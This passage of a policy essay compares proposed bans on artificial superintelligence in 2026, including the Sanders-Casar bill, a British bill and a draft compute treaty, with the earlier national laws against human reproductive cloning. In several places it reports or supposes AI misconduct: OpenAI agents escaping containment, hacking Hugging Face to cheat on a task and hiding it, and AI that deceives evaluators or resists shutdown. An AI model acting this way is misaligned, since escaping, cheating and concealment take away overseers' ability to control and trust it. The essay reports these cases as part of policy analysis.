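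PauseAI also draws a lesson that does not depend on the declaration. It correctly points out that countries passed their laws without a formal worldwide agreement and that there is no verified clone, and suggests that many separate national laws might be enough to prevent other dangerous technologies too. Dozens of parliaments banned reproductive cloning, mostly on their own initiative, so PauseAI has a fair reply to anyone who says that no country will legislate until all of them agree. But this does not show that the laws were enough to prevent cloning, because no clone is known from countries without a law either, and for most of the period nobody had the skill to make one.

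PauseAI thinks AI may be easier to restrict than some earlier technologies, partly because campaigners are "not going against a lot of companies that can lobby". That was true of reproductive cloning, which the biotechnology industry was happy to see banned, but it seems doubtful for AI. Aguirre, who also wants a prohibition, says most AI companies publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill he considered quite mild.

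### Whether the declaration established a norm

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched it on 22 September 2025. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), cites "past international agreements" on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

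A set of questions and answers published with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Arthur Grimonpont first drafted, makes the stronger claim that humanity has consistently established "binding rules" when the consequences of inaction were too serious. Its examples are the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, the Montreal Protocol, a recent treaty on the high seas and the 2005 declaration on cloning, which it says "established a crucial global norm" against the potential harms of reproductive cloning.

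The declaration is not binding, and fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Governments do widely share a norm against reproductive cloning, but they had already expressed it unanimously at UNESCO in 1997.

The UN declaration on cloning has been mistaken for a binding ban from the start. The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning* appeared before the General Assembly had voted, although the article explained that the text would not be legally binding and that a diplomat had called it intentionally ambiguous. The Global Call's cloning example needs a caveat to make this clear. One of the organisers offered to see whether they could add a caveat to another example, the Biological Weapons Convention, after a reader objected to it, citing its weak verification and Soviet cheating.

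The history of the declaration also counts against one of the campaign's arguments. The Global Call says that red lines are feasible because they represent "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". At the UN, the lowest common denominator was a ban on reproductive cloning, since every government condemned the practice. Dozens of them still refused a treaty limited to it because they thought it would tacitly approve research cloning. Similarly, a government that wants to stop all work on more powerful AI systems might refuse to sign a ban on self-replicating AI alone if it thought the treaty would make everything else look acceptable.

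The campaign suggests that the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting states to negotiate. The cloning talks began in much the same way in December 2001 but never reached treaty negotiations.

### What legislators cite instead

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and nobody mentioned cloning in either debate. On 8 January, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Harding recommended the example of Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos for research when, Harding said, embryos survived in the laboratory for only a couple of days. The limit has lasted forty years. Harding wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do the same for AI, and to settle what it ought to do before engineers discover its capabilities.

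Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers whether they would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard, he repeated Harding's example and added two more, a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He used the same precedents that February in an article for the news site Transformer, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. As a health minister in 2001, Hunt took the Human Reproductive Cloning Bill through the Lords, but he did not mention it on either occasion.

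Hunt's fertility example is less pre-emptive than he suggested. He told the Lords that Warnock's committee had set a standard for IVF long before science made the practice possible, but the first IVF baby was four years old when the committee began work. The 14-day rule did anticipate the science, but it limits research that the state otherwise allows under licence, while Hunt wants to stop anyone developing superintelligence until it is safe. The 1990 law that followed Warnock's report contains a closer parallel. It banned a form of human cloning that nobody had achieved, although its wording did not cover the method that later produced Dolly.

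Other supporters of restrictions also cited precedents other than cloning. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones chose the Montreal Protocol. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, compares its proposed prison terms of up to twenty years with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that before the first atomic test, scientists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

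Weapons treaties are poor examples of banning something before it exists, because states had already built the weapons. But they show rival powers accepting binding limits on something useful to them, which the cloning bans do not. That difference matters for the objections Hunt faced. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Baroness Neville-Jones saw no prospect of an international one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham argued that nuclear weapons had spread to North Korea even though they are hard to build and hide, and that superintelligence would be easier to build and hide. He feared that if Britain and its allies stopped alone, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. The cloning laws do little to answer that fear, because a country that banned cloning lost nothing if another country cloned someone first.

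## The superintelligence bills of 2026 compared with the cloning laws

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence must describe an offence that nobody has committed, as legislators did when they banned human reproductive cloning. By September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had proposed bans. The American bill would forbid superintelligence and several possible precursors to it.

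### What the American bill forbids

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts an AI system as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most fields, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The summary that Sanders and Casar published three weeks earlier also covered AI that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's performance test is still open to argument, because "human" performance could mean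 that of an average adult, an expert in each field or the best person alive, and each reading bans a different set of systems.

The bill also bans any system with a precursor trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, writes that it lists six such traits, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even for use inside the company that made it.

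Finally, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. Its sponsors define advanced AI by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns, and set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. A large technology company could train a model on this scale, but it is far beyond most university laboratories.

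The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

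### One transfer in a clinic, many steps in a company

The American bill would be much harder to apply than Britain's 2001 Act, which made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman.

| | Britain's Act of 2001 | The American bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait; continuing paused work |
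| Likely defendant | The person who places the embryo | A company, its executives, its engineers or its investors |
| Moment of the offence | The transfer | When a system reaches a level of ability or shows a trait, or when paused work goes ahead |
| What a court must establish | How the embryo was made and who placed it | What the system can do, or how much computation went into it |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 20 years |

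Suppose a company begins training a model in January, while the pause is in force. By March its chips have performed 10²⁵ operations. In May a tester finds that the model can design and run AI experiments without help, and by August, after more training, it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks.

The breach of the pause is the easiest to prove, since the company's computing records would show the total. Lawyers could still dispute whether the offence began in March, when the total passed the threshold, or in January, when engineers started a run that they expected to pass it. The precursor trait is harder to date because the model may have been able to run experiments since April, before anyone had tested for it. The August offence, which the bill exists to prevent, may not happen on any particular day, because whether a model beats people at 49 or 51 per cent of tasks depends on which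 tasks the testers include.

A doctor can find out what kind of embryo is in the dish before deciding whether to transfer it, but an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after making it. The bill partly allows for this because, as Schlangen points out, it criminalizes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. An engineer who expected a training run to produce a precursor trait could therefore be guilty if it did, even without wanting that result. If the law punished only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by not testing its models. Some rule like this seems necessary when developers can't be sure what they are making, though Schlangen considers the wider liability a fault in the bill.

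It is also unclear who would go to prison. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and the ban on funding could extend to investors who have never seen it. The ban on possession would seem to cover even someone who downloaded a freely available model that could hack computers.

### Why the bill does not wait for superintelligence

Prosecutors could not charge anyone with having built superintelligence until it existed. The same is true of most crimes, which the law normally tries to prevent through fear of punishment. But this works only if courts and police can still act afterwards, and a system that could disempower humanity, as in the bill's second definition, might be able to stop them. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the new department's duties would include supervising "the destruction of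 artificial superintelligence", which assumes that people would still be able to destroy it.

Cloning laws had a smaller version of this problem, because officials could stop a cloned pregnancy only by forcing an abortion. Britain therefore made it an offence to transfer a cloned embryo to a womb, about nine months before a birth. Research cloning never needed this step, but every cloned child would have, so the ban could prevent cloned births without restricting research.

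No known step in AI development serves the same purpose, so legislators have to use a substitute, such as a capability or an amount of computation. Any substitute will misclassify some models. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might be harmless, while a better-designed one trained with a third of the legal limit might be dangerous.

Another approach is to punish attempts. Germany's Embryo Protection Act does this for cloning, and the American bill would penalise attempts to violate its bans. An attempt normally requires intent, which some companies show by announcing that they are working towards superintelligence. But they could stop saying so and describe the same model as a better programming assistant. Brian Kerns's cloning bill of 2001 had a similar weakness. It also depended on intent, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what a scientist planned to do with an embryo that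 looked like any other.

### Whether anyone can ban what does not exist

Some critics oppose any legislation on superintelligence while it remains hypothetical. The virologist Angela Rasmussen wrote that "we should ban banning things based on hypothetical risks" and deal with actual ones. Her comment appears in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also thinks the proposal neglects present harms.

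The cloning laws show that a legislature can ban something that doesn't yet exist, as long as it can describe the conduct it forbids. Germany made human cloning a crime in 1990, six years before anyone had cloned a mammal from an adult cell.

The hard part is describing the banned technology accurately. British drafters tried three times in eighteen years, and the latest version may not cover embryo models. They were able to correct their mistakes because nobody used the gaps to clone a child, and even one cloned child would not have prevented Parliament from passing a better law. Sanders fears an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. If he is right, Congress might not get a chance to correct its law, which gives its drafters a reason to write a broad ban even if it covers some harmless systems.

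Marcus also calls the proposal naive about benchmarking (using standard tests to compare AI systems) and warns that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. Whoever chose the tests would largely decide what the law banned. The word "same" in Germany's cloning law gave lawyers there much less trouble, because they all knew which children the legislature meant.

### Whether the ban covers AI already in use

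Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories are already developing. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, they said that current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are precursor traits. Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen writes that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the bill also covers AI that automates it.

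The sponsors cite an incident that supports this reading. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for a task. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they also tried to hide their cheating. The agents seem to have shown at least two traits on the list, hacking and deceiving humans.

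The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop such systems. Under their plan, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after altering it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a system that is good at medical research may also be good at AI research, since both involve writing code, analysing data and planning experiments. Removing one ability without damaging the other could be difficult.

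Some of the traits also need a threshold. An AI that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and an AI chemistry tutor might slightly help someone design a weapon. Prosecutors will have to decide how much deception or help is too much unless the final text or the department's rules specify it.

AI companies cannot easily object to being judged on what their systems can do, because several have promised to judge themselves that way. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as promising to halt development, and Anthropic as promising to pause or delay it, if their technology advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe. The office presents the bill as holding them to these promises. Britain's 2001 Act similarly put into statute a regulator's promise never to license reproductive cloning. But the regulator was refusing permission for something nobody in Britain was doing, while the companies would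 have to stop work already under way. The superintelligence clause is therefore a pre-emptive ban in the same sense as the cloning laws, but the precursor clause is not.

### Casar's narrower ban and the British bill

In November Casar proposed a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that such a "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the next Congress and might even win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

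A narrower bill could forbid either a capability or a process. A ban on AI capable of automating AI research would face the same objection as the precursor clause, because such AI is already in use. The bill could instead forbid a company to let an AI system design and train its successor without human approval at each stage. Investigators could then look for particular decisions in the company's records. This would be closer to Britain's ban on transferring an embryo, because people would know when they were about to break the law. But employees could approve each stage without understanding it, and a company could still build superintelligence with humans nominally in charge.

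The British bill comes from the MP Alex Sobel. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Sobel also chairs a parliamentary committee that made a separate, broader proposal the same week. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. Britain took a similar approach to embryos in 1990, when it required a licence for work on them, and specifically banned reproductive cloning eleven years later. A regulator can refuse to license dangerous work that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But its powers depend on how the law defines what needs a licence,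 as the government discovered in 2001 when a judge ruled that cloned embryos were not embryos under the 1990 Act.

### A treaty that limits computation and research

A draft treaty from 2025 avoids the need to test for superintelligence by regulating what developers use to build AI. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. The limit would be 10²³ for further training of an existing model, because that can make the model much more capable.

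The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. That threshold fits the limits on training, according to a rough calculation using the earlier figure for an H100.

| Operations in a training run | Draft treaty | American bill during the pause | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed | Allowed | Up to 18 days |
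| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed under supervision | Allowed | 18 days to 5 years |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Banned | Allowed | 5 to 50 years |
| Above 10²⁵ | Banned | Paused | More than 50 years |

The American bill would ban even a smaller model if it had a precursor trait. Someone with an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to exceed the treaty's main limit. Larger clusters are harder to hide because they need more chips, electricity and cooling.

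Limits on computation avoid the vagueness Schlangen objected to, since inspectors can count chips and operations without deciding whether a model is deceptive. But the limits become less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after two years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to build what once took 9 × 10²⁴. The draft treaty therefore also prohibits research that would make training more efficient or otherwise bring superintelligence closer, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

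The treaty's restrictions on research go further than those in any cloning law discussed above. Even total bans forbade making human embryos by nuclear transfer but not research into improving the technique. Scientists could still clone animals, and Mitalipov's team in Oregon practised on monkey eggs before it succeeded with human ones. To match the treaty, governments would have had to ban the monkey experiments too.

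### Which cloning laws the AI proposals resemble

The cloning laws named a technique, described a genetic result or prohibited the transfer of an embryo to a womb. The AI proposals use the first two approaches, probably without deliberate imitation, but contain no equivalent of the ban on embryo transfer.

| AI proposal | What it would control | Closest parallel in cloning law |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on superintelligence | A level of performance | German and Israeli bans on a genetic result |
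| American ban on precursor traits | Capabilities that might lead to superintelligence | Total bans, which forbid making the embryo as well as the child |
| American pause | Training computation | Britain's 1990 ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell |
| American charters | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | Britain's licensing system of 1990 |
| Draft treaty | Training computation, chips and research | A total ban extended to animal experiments |

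Bans on a genetic result are an imperfect parallel. A scientist who puts the nucleus of a person's skin cell into an egg knows whose genes the embryo will have, so German law can forbid that result in advance. Developers can only roughly forecast what a model will be able to do. The pause is more like the British clause of 1990, which precisely described one laboratory method but did not cover the next one. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is just as precise and could go out of date in the same way.

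Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that resembles Britain's 2008 law, which defined the embryos a clinic may use and excluded all others. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow AI tools and with systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build anything more powerful only after showing "with high assurance", to a capable independent authority, that they could control it. The authority would still need tests, but it could compare a new system with existing ones, which is easier than having to recognise superintelligence when nobody has seen it.

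### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting a ban

Marcus objects that only another act of Congress could undo the permanent ban on superintelligence. Cloning bans are normally permanent too. Of the eight countries in the earlier table of statutes, only Israel set an expiry date. But the National Bioethics Advisory Commission would probably have agreed with Marcus, since it wanted an American cloning ban to have a sunset clause.

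A closer precedent for combining a permanent ban with a temporary pause is the 2002 recommendation by the President's Council on Bioethics to ban reproductive cloning and place a moratorium on research cloning. The Council's moratorium would have ended on a fixed date, but the AI pause would end when a department had enough staff and rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them with people willing to write weak rules.

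Sanders used a stricter condition in a bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres. The moratorium would continue until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2025 statement on superintelligence among its reasons, but the bill does not use that statement's conditions of scientific consensus and public support.

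Israel's cloning law lapses unless the Knesset renews it. The gaps when the Knesset missed its deadlines did no known harm, but a similar gap in a ban on superintelligence would be more dangerous if companies had kept their chips and staff ready to resume work. A compulsory review like Australia's would avoid this problem, because the ban would stay in force while legislators re-examined the evidence.

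## Whether the conditions behind the cloning bans hold for superintelligence

In a 2023 online forum essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argued that governments could probably not hold back AI for more than a few decades without a global police state. Greg Colbourn, who wanted a pause, replied in the comments that a strong taboo would be enough if the world accepted that AI was likely to cause human extinction. He pointed out that nobody has needed a police state to prevent human cloning.

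Barnett thought such a taboo possible but unlikely, because AI differs from cloning. Well-funded companies were already trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he doubted that any had ever tried to clone people. He had the impression that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training an AGI would eventually cost about $1 million, after which people could copy it to other machines. The payoff from AGI would also be greater and come sooner. AI runs on chips that people use for video games, so a taboo would have to cover things that nobody minds. He also doubted that many people felt disgust at GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

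Colbourn answered most of these objections. He argued that a field can lose its powerful supporters, as eugenics did after the Nazis took it up. At first, governments would need to ban only very large collections of chips, which ordinary users do not own. Disgust at AI might come within a year or two, once it controlled robots that could do people's jobs. But he agreed with Barnett that the world might never reach a consensus on the danger, partly because a dangerous AI might behave well at first to deceive people. He compared arguing for a ban to arguing for a worldwide lockdown in December 2019, before Covid had killed many people.

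Their exchange touches on most of the conditions behind the cloning bans, and by late 2026 there is better evidence on each. One condition mostly does not hold for superintelligence. A partial ban on cloning did not restrict the research people wanted, but the abilities that might lead to superintelligence are largely the ones customers pay for.

### Money and state power

Zavos could have earned at most $7.5 million from his first hundred enquirers. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion amid heavy investment in AI, about 87,000 times Zavos's maximum. Anthropic was telling investors about a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The $30 trillion is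 what Anthropic would earn if it won every possible customer, so it is closer to an advertisement than a forecast. Investors still paid $83 a share when the company went public, and the price reached $98.85 on 30 November, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Companies with this much at stake lobby to protect their interests. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have led efforts through Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly policies. Nobody set up a comparable fund to defend reproductive cloning.

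Governments also want what AI can do for them, whereas none wanted cloned people. OpenAI writes that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems" because they see these systems as vital to their security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The race is close. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

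A country that allowed reproductive cloning while others banned it would have gained little more than a few clinics. Matthew Barnett thought that a country that built advanced AI while the rest abstained, however, might become richer than all of them combined within a decade, so some country would probably build it. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive despite governments' common interest in taxing capital because a country that undercuts the others attracts their money.

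Supporters of a ban reply that governments have forgone large profits before. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. It adds that heavy regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. Matthew Barnett, who opposes an indefinite pause, agrees about the effect of regulation and notes that American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

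Nuclear power is a better precedent than cloning for giving up something valuable, but an imperfect one. American regulators made new plants slow and expensive to build but did not forbid them, and the country had other ways to generate electricity. No rival gained a decisive advantage from the plants that Americans did not build.

The supplement has a better argument about what a ban would cost. Companies could go on selling today's models, and governments could exempt narrow medical AI with proper oversight, so the ban would take away only future gains. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because much of the money now going into data centres is a bet that AI will keep improving.

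Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar reply about state power. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, since it would strip every state of its sovereignty. A nuclear weapon is a tool, but Browne expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If he is right, superintelligence has little or no military value, because no state could control it. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, so he does not accept that it would be uncontrollable. A government will want either to get superintelligence before its rivals or to keep anyone from having it, depending on which of the two men it agrees with.

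### What the public wants

About nine in ten Americans opposed reproductive cloning, and the wording of the question made little difference. Americans are worried about AI too. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

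Support for a ban varies much more. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong backing for the American bill. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. An earlier poll, described in Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, but 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concludes from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it.

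The most useful evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, which reports how 1,007 likely voters answered six forced-choice questions. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its results warrant the same caution as the polls each side commissioned on research cloning.

| Source | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% in favour |
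| Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful systems or safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards or no regulation | 78% for standards, 8% for no regulation |

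Support for some kind of ban or pause therefore ranges from 21 to 68 per cent, depending on its scope and the alternative offered. The institute saw the same effect with data centres. The fuller *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says that support for a local data centre ban, worded the same way both times, fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre built under safety standards.

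These results look much more like the old polls on research cloning, which also varied with the wording, than like those on reproductive cloning. This is probably because people object for different reasons. Most opponents of cloning thought it morally wrong, and someone who thinks an act is wrong will not accept a safer version of it. People who fear that AI will take their job or get out of control can accept standards meant to prevent this.

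A survey question that mentioned the downsides of a ban would be a harder test of public support. Mentioning diseases made people more favourable to research cloning, so support for banning superintelligence might fall if a question mentioned the medicines superintelligence could discover, or the possibility of China taking the lead. Support might also rise if the question mentioned extinction.

Supporters of a ban can reply that standards may have the same effect as a ban. If the law lets a company build a more powerful system only after proving it safe, and nobody knows how to prove that, then nobody can legally build one. Matthew Barnett warned of this. He doubted that companies could meet such a standard in decades, or perhaps centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so he expected a temporary pause to become indefinite. Many of the 66 per cent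 who preferred standards might accept that outcome, but nobody has asked them to choose it.

Opposition to superintelligence, like opposition to cloning, comes from a wide range of people, as the signatories of the 2025 statement show, but it varies more by age. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, concern rose from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Colbourn's prediction of disgust has only partly come true. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from the previous April, and growing majorities feared its effects on jobs and education. Fear of losing a job can lead to regulation, but it differs from the disgust that made cloning unthinkable.

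### What the developers want

Dolly's creators and the biotechnology industry condemned human reproductive cloning at once, but they gave up nothing by doing so because they did not want to do it. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI are now proposing to restrain their main business. They would be giving up more, though their proposals stop well short of a ban.

Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he also argues against stopping, because careful developers who do not build AI deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The November essay more bluntly describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei says there that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

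That essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve future ones. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors do not seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much.

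Critics thought these delays far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026) compares the race to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that Anthropic would need six more generations of its model Claude, once AI was improving itself, to reach the capabilities that worry him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, which would delay those capabilities substantially but not prevent them.

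OpenAI published its own proposal the same day Amodei published his. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, but also that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They want the leading companies to agree on two principles: "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology,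 called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

In the cloning debate, the scientists who defended research cloning took the position closest to this one. They accepted strict rules, and sometimes asked for them, but opposed any law that would have stopped the work. Experts supported a partial ban on cloning, whereas legislators who want to ban superintelligence must act against the advice of the companies that understand it best. These legislators can still cite scientists outside those companies, such as Hinton and Bengio.

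They can also cite the companies' own doubts. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI says it then paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". The company has also asked for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

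These statements might make it easier for a government to impose a limit, since the companies could hardly call the idea absurd. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a reason to judge the statements by what the companies do. Anthropic hopes to lead its rivals towards safer practices by being ahead of them, but Mowshowitz objects that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

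### Whether governments could detect a violation

A private clinic could probably hide a cloned pregnancy, even though it takes nine months and requires a hospital. Training a frontier AI model is currently harder to hide. It may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026). (Peter Barnett, who is not Matthew Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty on superintelligence.) Inspectors would know where to look, because most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips.

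Superintelligence differs from cloning in that legislators may be able to detect the making of a dangerous system but have little hope of controlling it afterwards. A finished model can run on a few chips, and the files of the best freely available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and even if a company deleted them all, it could not prove this to a foreign government.

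Peter Barnett argues that even the first opportunity is disappearing. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more countries. Researchers are learning to split a training run across distant sites, so that no single site looks suspicious. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year.

At either end of that range, improved methods would within years let unregistered chips train a model that they cannot train today. Under the draft treaty, the owner of 16 H100 chips would not have to register them, and in six months those chips could perform about 10²³ operations. Suppose training a certain model takes 10²⁶ operations today, a thousand times as many. If methods improve threefold each year, the same model will come within reach of the unregistered chips in a little over six years, and if they improve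 sixtyfold, in about twenty months.

The argument supports Colbourn's claim in the 2023 exchange that governments can begin by controlling large collections of chips and leave gamers alone, but it also supports Matthew Barnett's claim that this becomes less effective with time. He estimated that even if an international ban raised the price of chips by 1,000 per cent, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel the increase within a decade. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, but then his objection about policing applies again, because a new training method may be only an idea in somebody's head. Peter Barnett answers that few researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly. That would work only until AI systems could do the research themselves.

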